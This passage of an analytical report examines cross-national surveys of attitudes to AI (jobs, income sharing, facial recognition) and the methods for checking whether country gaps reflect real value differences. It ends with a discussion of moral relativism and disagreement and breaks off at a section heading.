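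Many of those reasons concerned purpose. About 60% of participants agreed with someone who wrote that working was part of their purpose in life, but 62% agreed that a guaranteed income would let people "do meaningful things without having to work just to survive". Both camps want meaningful activity but disagree about whether it requires a job. Few were defending the job they had. Only 26.6% said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 66.8% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

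Other reasons were about moral decay, and people disagreed far more about these than about the choice itself. Agreement that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence" was 10% among Buddhist participants and 75% among those in Indonesia. Agreement that it would lead to boredom, violence and a loss of meaning was 10% among Buddhists and 74% in Western Asia. These reasons come closest to dystopian judgments, because a person who expects a society to sink into idleness and drugs would presumably refuse to live there, while one who would merely miss having a job might put up with it.

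These are also the least reliable numbers in the study. The average country again had about 16 participants, and 75% of 16 is 12 people. CIP also picked out the groups that disagreed most, which exaggerates the differences. If half the people in each of 50 groups agreed with a statement, and a pollster asked 16 people from each group, chance alone would typically put more than 50 percentage points between the highest and lowest results.

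Buddhist participants agreed least with all five of the moral-decay statements that CIP highlights, so chance alone is a less likely explanation. But all five results involve the same few people, and many of the votes that Remesh attributes to them are probably predictions. The comparison is also between a religion and a country, so religion, wealth or something else could explain the gap.

### Sharing the wealth from AI

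Nearly half of participants (46%) thought people should share in AI's benefits because AI draws on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the personal data used in training. Compensation was the leading reason in the Middle East and North Africa (50%). It also led in Europe, but only by 41% to 39%.

Participants' answers about how to share the wealth look contradictory. When CIP asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, while cash came last with 10%. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67% chose direct cash payments to people and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. At least 57% of participants must have chosen cash for the fund but something else for their community.

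The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them. It has some evidence for this, as 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right and 48.7% named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund. For a worldwide fund, 69% wanted a large representative council to run it. Only 11% wanted governments to appoint the council's members, while 48% wanted them chosen for expertise and 34% wanted them elected.

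But the two questions differ in more than who delivers the help. One is about what people want in their own community, and the other is about what an international body should hand out. A global fund could send money to people's phones fairly easily, but would struggle to run a bus service in Lima. Someone who trusts their government completely could sensibly want public services from it and cash from the fund.

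Participants may also have pictured the fund as poverty relief. When CIP asked which regions the fund should serve first, 64% said the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and cash is a natural way to help poor people. The wording may have contributed too. In CIP's description, the popular option offers "free" services and lists four of them, while the unpopular one mentions the government.

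CIP publishes its data, so researchers could check whether people who distrust their government switched to cash more often than people who trust it. If both groups switched equally often, distrust would be a poor explanation. A better test would offer everyone the same list of benefits and randomly vary whether a city, a national government or a global fund paid for them.

### Forecasts of jobs lost and gained

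In August 2025, the polling company YouGov asked people in nine Western countries whether AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. In every country, the most common answer was that it would. The share who said so ranged from 45% to 66% and was highest in Britain and Australia. Between 6% and 14% expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

The English-speaking countries were generally more negative. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 33–36% were worried about AI's effect on their future career, compared with 21–28% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Views of AI's effect on job security so far differed even more, with net scores (positive minus negative answers) of −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

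People were much less worried about their own current jobs. Depending on the country, only 16–27% of workers were worried, and the English-speaking countries did not stand out on this question.

The division by language looks less convincing in a larger set of countries. Between February and June 2026, Pew asked more than 50,000 people in 37 countries how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the results, puts the share expecting fewer jobs at 76% in both Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States and 68% in Greece. The shares in Britain (61%) and France (60%) were almost equal.

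Pew's survey is also the best available check on claims about poorer countries, because Pew generally uses probability samples abroad and included places such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan. But it covers only high- and middle-income countries, so it leaves out the poorest. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected AI to mean fewer jobs, 13% expected little difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth than job losses, by 27% to 26%.

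### Whether poorer countries are more optimistic

Two other international surveys give very different impressions. The *FII Priority Compass* (2025) is an Ipsos survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries, commissioned by the FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit that hosts investment conferences. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports the survey's results for the "Global South", roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Gallup International, unrelated to the American company Gallup, asked 60,458 people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports those results as the share who were worried minus the share who were not.

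| Survey | What it measured | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Expect AI to mean fewer jobs in their country | 71% in the US | 26% in Nigeria |
| FII Institute, 2025 | Expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys | 35% | 58% |
| Gallup International, 2025–26 | Worried about own job, minus not worried | −20 | +7 |

People in poorer countries look more optimistic on the first two measures but more anxious on the last. Worry was highest in the Philippines (+61), India (+40) and Indonesia (+36), and among the lowest in Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark.

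The results are compatible if worry depends on how much losing a job would hurt as well as how likely it is. A Dane who expects AI to destroy many jobs may feel safe because they can count on unemployment benefits, while a Filipino with no such support may be frightened by a much smaller risk. In Gallup International's data, people with less education were more worried, which fits this account because they usually have less to fall back on.

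In the Philippines, people's worries about AI and jobs differ from their predictions. Filipinos were more likely to tell Pew that they were unsure what AI would do to jobs than that it would cut them. Yet *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that they were the most worried in the ISSP's 2024 survey on digital societies. On average across the survey's 29 countries, about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs that humans do now.

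Bautista and colleagues also calculated that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI. That share still allows for large national gaps. If 60% of people worldwide agree with a statement, and country accounts for 6% of the variation, agreement in a country would typically be about 12 points above or below the average.

Low percentages can mislead too. Among Pakistanis with an opinion, a small majority were worried about AI replacing their work (13% were worried and 10% were not). The Express Tribune's article reports that "only 13%" were worried, but the figure is low largely because 52% had no paid work and about 26% gave no answer.

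### Less exposure, more to gain, or unusual samples

One explanation for the milder forecasts in poorer countries is that AI threatens fewer jobs there. TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026) reports World Bank estimates that AI threatens 14.2% of jobs in rich economies and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* attributes the lower exposure partly to differences in the work people do. AI can do much of a payroll clerk's job but hardly any of a roofer's. If this explanation is right, Nigerians and Americans could both be making reasonable forecasts about their own economies.

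Exposure can also mean having heard about AI. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, pointed out that people in richer countries have heard more about AI and that people who know more about it are more likely to expect job losses. If awareness is the main reason countries differ, people in poorer countries should come to expect more job losses as news about AI spreads, even if few jobs there are at risk.

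Pew's data only partly support this. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, but TechSpot notes that much of the gap was due to other people being unsure. Much of the apparent optimism in poorer countries may therefore be uncertainty. Latin American opinion also counts against a simple link with awareness. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analysed answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that fear of losing jobs to AI and robots peaked in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

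AI use at work doesn't follow national income either. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 58% of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, but more than 80% did in India, China, Nigeria and several other emerging economies. But most workers in India and Nigeria are self-employed or work informally, so employees' answers are weak evidence about how other workers there use AI.

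Another explanation is that people in poorer countries have more to gain. In the Public First poll, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links such optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 80% of participants from Sub-Saharan Africa thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 young adults in ten African and South Asian countries, reported by Stuff, nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning.

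Hopes for better schools and clinics can explain why someone welcomes AI overall, but not why that person would expect fewer job losses, which is what Pew measured. Within countries, the people who might seem to have the most to gain are less hopeful. In the Global Dialogue, 59% of financially comfortable participants believed that AI's benefits would reach them personally, compared with 40% of those who were struggling.

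The third explanation is that pollsters in poorer countries reach mostly early adopters. In a poll for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries. Nairametrics' *Nigeria leads global AI adoption for learning and work* (2026) cited the poll as showing that 88% of Nigerian adults had used an AI chatbot. But many Nigerians do not use the internet at all, so that figure can only describe people like those in the online sample.

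Unusual samples could explain some of the most enthusiastic results. They explain Pew's results less well, since Pew also reaches people offline and still found far less pessimism in Nigeria than in the United States. But Pew did not find the confident majority that the FII Institute found, perhaps partly because Pew's respondents could answer that AI would make little difference to jobs.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need probability samples from both rich and poor countries that include people who are offline. They would record each person's occupation and ask separately about jobs in the country, the person's own job and the benefits they expect. If people in the same occupation, such as payroll clerks, made similar forecasts in Lagos and London, exposure to automation would be the likely reason for the gap between the countries. If Nigerians who are offline were much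 gloomier than those online, early adopters would be making the online polls look too optimistic. Giving a random half of respondents information about what AI can already do would show whether awareness changes forecasts.

Some of the data may come soon. Gallup is including people who do not use AI in its 2026 World Poll, and its test interviews suggest that many of them can give considered answers. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) interviewed people mainly by phone in 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Comparing phone and online answers to identical questions in those countries would be a cheap way to start testing the early-adopter explanation.

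## Checking whether a difference between countries is a difference in values

Two publics differ in values if they judge the same society differently even when they picture it the same way, know the same facts about it and say what they think. Few surveys compare people under those conditions. A gap between countries can also have other causes, and each needs its own check. The pollster may have reached different kinds of people, or the question may have meant different things to them. Some people may have hidden their opinions or lacked information. They may also live under different governments and on different incomes.

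Broad values seem to predict opinions of AI only modestly. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to study who thinks AI is good for humanity. It sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. The strongest predictor was general optimism about science and technology, which is as much a belief about what technology does as a value.

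### Who answered

Recruiting survey respondents differently can make two countries with identical views appear to disagree. Suppose that in both Country A and Country B, 70% of urban graduates and 40% of everyone else accept some AI system. If urban graduates make up 80% of the online panel in A and 30% in B, a pollster will find 64% acceptance in A and 49% in B. Weighting the answers by age and sex would barely narrow that gap.

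Real panels differ in this way, though usually by less. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The sample had slightly too few people over 65 in eight countries and leaned towards city-dwellers in three. For two countries, the researchers had no reliable data on where people lived.

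The way a survey is carried out can also produce differences between countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about military uses of AI. Ipsos adjusted its quotas slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time. It also removed 1,629 people across the nine countries for rushing, giving the same answer to every question in a grid or failing attention checks. People who skip questions drop out of the averages too. Only 567 of the 1,000 French respondents have a score on the overall scale of support for military AI, compared with 694 of the 1,000 Spaniards, apparently because the rest left at least one of its six questions unanswered.

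A gap between countries fails this check if it shrinks a lot when one compares similar people, such as graduates in their thirties in large cities, or when a probability sample answers the same question. If the gap is about as wide within every such group, recruitment is a less likely cause. Recruitment could still matter, because people who install an app to earn vouchers may differ from their neighbours in ways nobody recorded.

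### Whether the question means the same thing

Jungherr and colleagues published their questions in each language, so readers can check how translation changed them. They wrote the questionnaire in German, and translators put it into English and then from English into the other languages. German respondents judged the statement that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat to humanity, while British respondents judged the statement that it "could pose existential threats". The weaker claim is easier to agree with, and Britons averaged 5.60 on a seven-point agreement scale, against 5.03 for Germans. Similarly, the German statement on jobs is that AI will destroy many of them, while the English one is that AI is "likely" to cause widespread displacement. Britons averaged 5.36 and Germans 4.49.

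The wording can't fully explain the British lead, since Italians also read "could" and averaged 4.85, below the Germans. But it is impossible to tell how much of that lead comes from British opinion and how much from the translation.

Gillespie and colleagues used back-translation, a common safeguard in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language and researchers look for discrepancies. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) rejected it when preparing a Polish version of a scale of attitudes to AI, because it favours literal translations that can miss the intended meaning. Instead, they had two people translate the scale independently and then agree on the best version. Back-translation would probably have caught the change from "will" to "could". It is less likely to catch a literally correct word whose associations differ between countries, as those of "surveillance"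 may.

Even with a perfect translation, people use answer scales differently. Some agree with nearly everything, and others avoid the ends of a scale. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were somewhat more supportive of it. The researchers suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. A tendency to pick high numbers could also have contributed to this result, because it would raise a person's scores on both risk and support.

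Researchers can test for some of these problems if they ask several questions about the same attitude. They assume that each answer depends on the attitude roughly like this:

answer = starting level + weight × attitude + chance

Measurement invariance means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way everywhere, and it comes in levels. A question's starting level is how high people tend to answer it regardless of their attitude, and its weight is how much their answer rises as their attitude becomes more favourable.

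| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether people have the same broad attitude at all |
| Metric | The weights | Relationships, such as whether young people are more favourable |
| Scalar | The weights and the starting levels | Averages |

Suppose people in two countries have the same attitude to AI, but politeness makes people in one country answer half a point higher. Their answers could pass the metric test, because people who favour AI more still give higher answers in both countries. But that country's average would be half a point too high, and only the scalar test would detect the error.

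Talik and colleagues ran these tests on answers from 511 Poles, 230 Britons and 300 Americans. Their scale has four statements: AI will improve my life, AI will improve my work, I will use AI in the future, and AI is positive for humanity. The four belonged together in all three countries. Their weights matched except for that of the statement about humanity, which the researchers had to let differ between countries. This might be because the printed Polish version of that statement adds that AI "brings benefits to humanity". The starting levels did not match. When the researchers required them to be equal, a standard measure of model fit fell by 0.025, more than the 0.010 they had allowed.

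A higher average in the United States than in Poland would therefore be weak evidence that Americans like AI more. Since a comparison of three fairly similar Western countries can fail the test, researchers should not assume that a comparison between Germany and China would pass. But a five-item scale of people's confidence in learning to use AI passed the scalar test across 12 countries on six continents. Many researchers never run the test. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool* reports considerably more positive attitudes to AI among German participants than Serbian ones, but warns that invariance was not checked.

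The overall scale of support for military AI also failed the scalar test, so the Spanish average of 5.15 and the British average of 4.61 are not safely comparable. In all nine countries, though, people gave their lowest rating to a system that kills without human intervention. That result is more useful because a habit of picking low numbers would affect all six uses, so it couldn't easily change which one comes last.

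This testing requires more than one question, but most headline figures about AI come from single questions. One remedy is to describe an imaginary person, such as someone who would allow face-matching at airports but nowhere else, and ask respondents how accepting of the technology that person is. Everyone is rating the same person, so a national difference in the ratings would suggest a difference in language or in how people use the scale. Without such a question, the clearest sign that a gap may not reflect values is that it changes size or direction when the wording changes.

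### Whether people say what they think

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. To find out how many people support police use of facial recognition, for example, a pollster could randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the control group read four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and say only how many they agree with. People in the other group do the same with those four statements plus "I support police use of facial recognition".

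Suppose the control group agrees with 2.1 items on average and the group with the extra item agrees with 2.7. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about as many of the harmless statements, so the difference of 0.6 must come from the extra item. Each supporter adds one to the count and everyone else adds nothing, so estimated support is 60%. If 80% had said yes when asked directly, the pollster would conclude that direct questions overstate support by 20 points.

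The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of one item in the counts, the 60% estimate would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

Researchers have mostly used list experiments in China to study support for the government. *When Chinese citizens are surveyed anonymously, support for party and government plummets*, a summary by USC Dornsife, describes two online surveys that Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) ran in 2020 with about 2,000 people each. When asked directly, 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping, but the list experiments put his support nearly 30 points lower. USC Dornsife reports that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese Communist Party by up to 28.5 points. That figure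 is better read as an average than as a maximum, because agreement that China's system of government is best fell further, from 86% under direct questioning to just over 50% in the list experiments.

Other list experiments have found much less concealment. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) describes one by Tang, a nationally representative survey conducted face to face in 2012–13. When asked directly, 92% of respondents said they trusted the central government, while the list experiment put the figure at 88%, a gap of 4 points. Two online studies by other researchers found gaps of 25 and 28 points.

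Nicholson and Huang's own survey of 1,602 internet users in 2018 found gaps between direct answers and the list experiment of 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 for local government. These estimates are very uncertain. The list experiment estimated trust in the central government at 76.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 97%, which includes the 90.4% who expressed trust when asked directly. A meta-analysis by Blair, Coppock and Moor estimated that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average.

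Carter, Carter and Schick argue that Tang's design did not conceal people's answers well enough. Others could check some of the harmless items, such as attending a sports match every week, and interviewers elsewhere have seen respondents count items on their fingers. People who feared that their answers could be worked out would have given the same guarded answer both times, which would make the gap look small. Fear of online monitoring could likewise make Carter, Carter and Schick's own estimates of support too high.

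However, longer lists may lower counts even when nobody is afraid. In the invented example, suppose people reading five statements lose track slightly more often than people reading four, so that the five-statement group's average is 2.6 instead of 2.7. Estimated support would drop to 50%, and the pollster would report ten points of concealment that did not exist. One solution is to give the control group a fifth statement that nobody will agree with, such as "I have walked on the Moon," so that both lists are the same length. Researchers can also run the experiment on an opinion that people have no reason to hide. If the list still gives a lower figure than the direct question, its length is probably the cause.

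How much people conceal seems to depend on the subject and the person. Nicholson and Huang also asked about the removal of the presidential term limit in 2018. Among people who took a side, 59.6% supported it when asked directly, but the estimate from the list was 37%. People who tend to adjust their behaviour to make a good impression concealed more, but only about their trust in the central government. This suggests that people conceal their views out of good manners as well as fear.

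Ethnic minorities may hide their views the most. When asked directly, they expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority did, but USC Dornsife reports that Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support in the list experiments. Direct questions about surveillance could therefore be least reliable for the people the state watches most closely.

A gap between countries doesn't count as a difference in values if it shrinks in list experiments. Researchers would have to run these experiments in both China and Germany, because Germans may be embarrassed to admit that they like surveillance. They can't use the Chinese studies of trust in the government and support for the party to correct answers about cameras, because questions about cameras are probably less sensitive.

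### What people know

People can answer sincerely but lack facts that would change their minds. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested this with 750 students at three Chinese universities. Some read about a social credit system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, some read about both cases, and a control group read about neither. Learning about the repressive use lowered support, while stressing social order did not raise it.

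*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, gives the drop as 12% and average support as 7.5 out of 10. The drop appears to be a relative decline, not one of 12 percentage points. Average support would then have fallen by 0.9 to about 6.6, so students who had read about the repression still leaned towards approval.

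State media rarely mention such uses. Of about 650 state media reports on social credit that the researchers examined, 2.8% had a negative tone, and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression. Students who relied only on state media reacted more strongly to the information. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among those who had learned about social credit from state media, although people who already trust the government may also prefer its news.

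Some people approved for reasons other than ignorance. According to SCCEI, people who trusted others less were more supportive because they thought the system would make people more trustworthy.

In June and July 2023, researchers extended this work to surveillance and censorship more generally. They showed 4,507 people in mainland China one of nine versions of a story about Xiao Zhang, an invented character with an ordinary daily life. Depending on the version, the state monitored everyone, monitored Zhang in particular or did neither, and censorship varied in the same way. Participants then said how they would feel in Zhang's place and what they thought of both Zhang's situation and the real government's digital policies.

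Every version with surveillance or censorship reduced positive feelings such as happiness and security, and the reduction was almost twice as large when the state monitored Zhang personally as when it monitored everyone. In 50 interviews with 64 people in ten cities, many said they hardly noticed cameras in public places, but some were shocked or disgusted to learn that someone was monitoring their private chats. So people who imagine themselves as part of a crowd may object little to "surveillance".

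Reading about control made people judge Zhang's situation more harshly but had little detectable effect on their opinion of real policies. On average, answers about real life were 4.9% more positive than answers about the story. The researchers suggest that people were being careful, or that they rationalise the control they live with. A simpler possibility is that the story was fictional, so readers had no particular reason to revise their opinion of the actual government.

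Support for a system can also depend on which of its functions people have learned about. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China’s social credit system*, showed 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of social credit. The Western account reduced support among participants who had also learned that the system monitors social behaviour, but made no difference among those who had learned that it monitors financial behaviour. A Chinese respondent who thinks of unpaid loans and a German who thinks of political loyalty could disagree about "social credit" without disagreeing about any particular system.

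Chinese experiments alone can't show that ignorance explains a gap with another country, because the same facts might lower approval there too. Karpa and Rochlitz described a government platform that would speed up bureaucracy but also use personal data and camera footage to punish lawbreakers. Among respondents who read only this description, 74.8% approved in Estonia, 70.1% in Russia, 66.7% in Turkey, 65.9% in Germany and 45.9% in the United States. Others also read that the platform could identify people who took part in an unauthorised protest and ban them from public transport. That lowered Russian approval to 45.9%, a fall of 24 percentage points, or about a third. Approval also fell in the other countries, though the drop in the United States could have been due to chance.

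A difference between countries does not count as a difference in values if it narrows when both publics receive the same facts. Whether uninformed approval should carry less moral weight is a separate question.

### Political regime and income

People in richer countries are warier of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 84% of people in emerging economies accept its use, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Since most advanced economies are democracies, the difference could be due to wealth, political systems or neither.

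*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares the average answers from these 47 countries with their scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The acceptance question seems to have had five answer options, from "not at all" to "completely". The table shows how much average acceptance changes with each extra point on the index.

| Other differences between countries that the researchers held constant | Change in acceptance per point of democracy |
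|---|---|
| None | −0.133 |
| Age, sex, education and national income | −0.066 |
| Knowledge of AI, self-rated skill and training | −0.034 |
| All of the above | −0.046 |

If one country scores 2 on the index and another scores 9, expected acceptance without controls is 7 × 0.133 = 0.93 points lower in the more democratic country, nearly a full step on a five-step scale. With all the controls, the expected difference is 7 × 0.046 = 0.32 points. The controls remove about two-thirds of the original relationship, and the remaining estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.08 per index point.

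The relationship persisted when the researchers used two other measures of democracy, when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those from 2017. Accounting for democracy also reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40%.

Still, 47 country averages can't show that democracy makes people wary of AI. Less democratic countries differ from democracies in their news media, in who joins online panels and in how people use answer scales, and any of these could produce the same pattern. Researchers can't hold everything constant with so few countries, and the full analysis already has 11 explanatory variables, about one for every four countries. Using the 2017 scores makes it less likely that recent AI changed the political systems, but something that affected both democracy and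 attitudes before 2017 could still explain the pattern.

The controls also have problems. Holding AI skills constant makes sense if people accept AI because they know how to use it. But people who like AI may also learn more about it, and then the control removes part of what the researchers want to explain. And because people rated their own skills, a habit of giving high answers would raise both their skill scores and their acceptance scores.

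We also can't draw certain conclusions about individuals from averages. Even if the strongest supporters of democracy were the people keenest on AI in every one of the 47 countries, the less democratic countries could still have higher average enthusiasm for AI for some other reason. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that their results are correlations. Karpa and Rochlitz, who gave people in five countries the same description of one system, found no conclusive effect of regime type, although five countries are too few to rule one out. Asking the same questions repeatedly in countries whose political systems change would provide better evidence.

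A gap between two countries fails this check if it disappears when comparing countries with similar regimes and incomes, or people in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include recent events. In 2020, for example, fear for their health made people considerably more willing to give up rights. Two publics may still differ in values even if the gap fails the check, because a government that controls schools and news for decades may change what people value, though that difference might not outlast the government.

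### Facial recognition in Germany and China

In Kostka and colleagues' 2019 survey, the gap between China and Germany was 29 points for facial recognition in general (67% in China, 38% in Germany) and 13 points for government use.

The samples probably explain part of the gap. The survey covered only internet users, who made up a smaller share of the population in China. Nicholson and Huang observe that online samples in China tend to be young and educated, and Carter, Carter and Schick found graduates 10 to 20 points more supportive of the party than people with only an early middle-school education. High earners were more accepting than low earners in China and less accepting in Germany, so the gap would widen if both samples had too many high earners. If the survey could not reach a third of Chinese adults, and only 38% of those accepted the technology, as in Germany, acceptance in China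 would still be 57%. That would leave a gap of 19 points for the technology in general and, on the same assumption, about 9 points for government use.

There is little evidence that the question behind the 29-point gap meant the same thing to both publics. Measurement invariance can't be tested with a single question, and the gap more than halves when the question specifies government use. In the Ipsos survey from the same year, the two publics were equally likely to favour unlimited government use.

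The remaining 13-point gap could depend on whether Chinese respondents answered sincerely. If they overstated their acceptance of government use by 4 points, the size of the overstatement in Tang's study of trust, the gap would be 9 points. An overstatement of 13.7 points would eliminate it, and one of 28.5 would put true Chinese acceptance about 15 points below the German figure. The largest correction is hard to believe, because frightened respondents should have been most accepting of the government's use of the technology, but Chinese respondents were 20 points less accepting of it than of private use.

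Neutral answers may hide some opposition. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, a list experiment estimated that 44% of people who had answered neutrally supported removing the term limit, with a margin of about 26 points, which leaves 56% who did not. If the same share of neutral Chinese respondents privately opposed facial recognition in general, opposition would rise from 9% to 23%, still below the 31% in Germany.

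Evidence on the role of information is missing because none of the experiments gave Chinese and German respondents the same facts about facial recognition. Learning about repression would probably lower acceptance in both countries, but it is unclear whether the gap would narrow.

Comparing Germany with China also can't separate the effects of regime and income, because Germany is both richer and more democratic. Adding Britain and the United States helps a little. On government use, the three rich democracies were within 5 points of each other, and China was 9 points above the nearest. That gap is consistent with an effect of political system, but China was the only autocracy in the survey, so the gap could equally reflect anything else distinctive about China.

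The 29-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how far German and Chinese values differ. Part of the 13-point gap may reflect values, but plausible levels of sampling error and insincere answers could together account for all of it. A better study would describe the same police system to probability samples in both countries, tell a random half of each sample how the police could misuse it, and measure support with both a list experiment and a direct question.

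## Deciding whether public approval makes an AI-managed society acceptable

In a hypothetical country, cameras identify everyone who walks down a street or enters a station. The government keeps a record of each person's movements for five years, and the police use AI to search it for suspicious patterns. Two-thirds of residents accept this and a third do not, while most people in other countries find it dystopian. These hypothetical figures pass the checks for sampling, translation, sincerity and knowledge of the basic facts, so the two publics really do disagree about the same society. No existing survey has found a case this clear, and better polling could not settle whether the approval of two-thirds makes the society acceptable.

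### Relativism and the society's own standards

Moral relativists think public approval can make an AI-managed society acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines their view as the belief that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. On this view, a country that monitors its residents with cameras may be acceptable by its own standards and unacceptable by its critics', and there is no further fact about who is right. Unlike moral skeptics, who deny that anyone has moral knowledge, relativists can say that the residents know their cameras are acceptable.

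Even a relativist needs more than the poll, because a society's standards can differ from its majority's opinion of one policy. If people in the monitored country generally condemn reading a neighbour's letters or following a stranger home, the two-thirds may be misapplying their own standards. A relativist must also decide which society counts. Suppose most of the dissenters belong to a religious minority with strict rules about privacy. The cameras would then be acceptable by the nation's standards but wrong by the minority's, and we couldn't use relativism alone to decide which standards should govern the street they share.

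Relativism does not require tolerance, though some people favour it because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes, it encourages us to understand other cultures on their own terms. If the critics' standards require them to oppose mass surveillance everywhere, by those standards they should oppose it in the monitored country too.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

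The best-known argument from moral disagreement comes from the philosopher John Mackie, who called it the argument from relativity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups within a society.
2. These differences might arise because moral beliefs reflect people's ways of life, or because people are perceiving objective values and most of them perceive those values badly.
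3. The explanation from ways of life is better. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. The differences therefore give us some reason to doubt that objective values exist.

Mackie knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, while Mackie thought that people disagree about morality because they live in different ways. The monitored country seems to fit this account. Its residents may approve of the cameras because they grew up with them.

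But this conclusion is of little use to anyone defending the cameras. Mackie thought that people who make moral claims mean to state objective facts, and that the claims are false because there are no such facts. If he is right, "the state is right to watch everyone" and "the state is wrong to watch everyone" are both false. To get from his premises to relativism, one has to add that moral claims were only ever about a society's standards.

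The argument is also easy to overstate. In a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the second premise is that the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no objective moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* calls this common reading questionable, because Mackie explains the disagreement by people's different ways of life, and that explanation is compatible with moral facts existing or not existing. For example, people could approve of cameras out of habit and happen to be right. If Mackie's explanation is correct, we can account for moral disagreement without assuming that there are moral facts, which removes one possible reason to believe in them. A direct argument against moral facts needs a further premise, such as that people in good conditions would come to agree on them.

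Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, can accept that premise and point out that conditions are rarely good. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists the usual explanations for disagreement. Sometimes people apply the same principle to different circumstances. For example, two publics may both believe that a state should track everyone only in an emergency, but the monitored public has suffered a bombing every month while its critics have not had one in decades. Sometimes people disagree about facts, such as whether cameras prevent crime. Self-interest can also distort judgment, for example among officials whose jobs depend on the system.

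Disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery, but few now think it was acceptable wherever most people accepted it. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, is surprised that so many people think disagreement undermines moral realism.

A realist can still treat the two-thirds majority as evidence. Some philosophers, called conciliationists, think that people should become less confident in a belief when they learn that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees. The residents know what daily life under the cameras is like, and the critics may know more about how such systems have gone wrong elsewhere. If neither group is clearly better placed, both should be less confident. But the size of the majority matters less than it seems. If 40 million people took their opinion from the same state broadcaster, their agreement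 is much weaker evidence than 40 million independent opinions would be.

### What cross-cultural experiments can show

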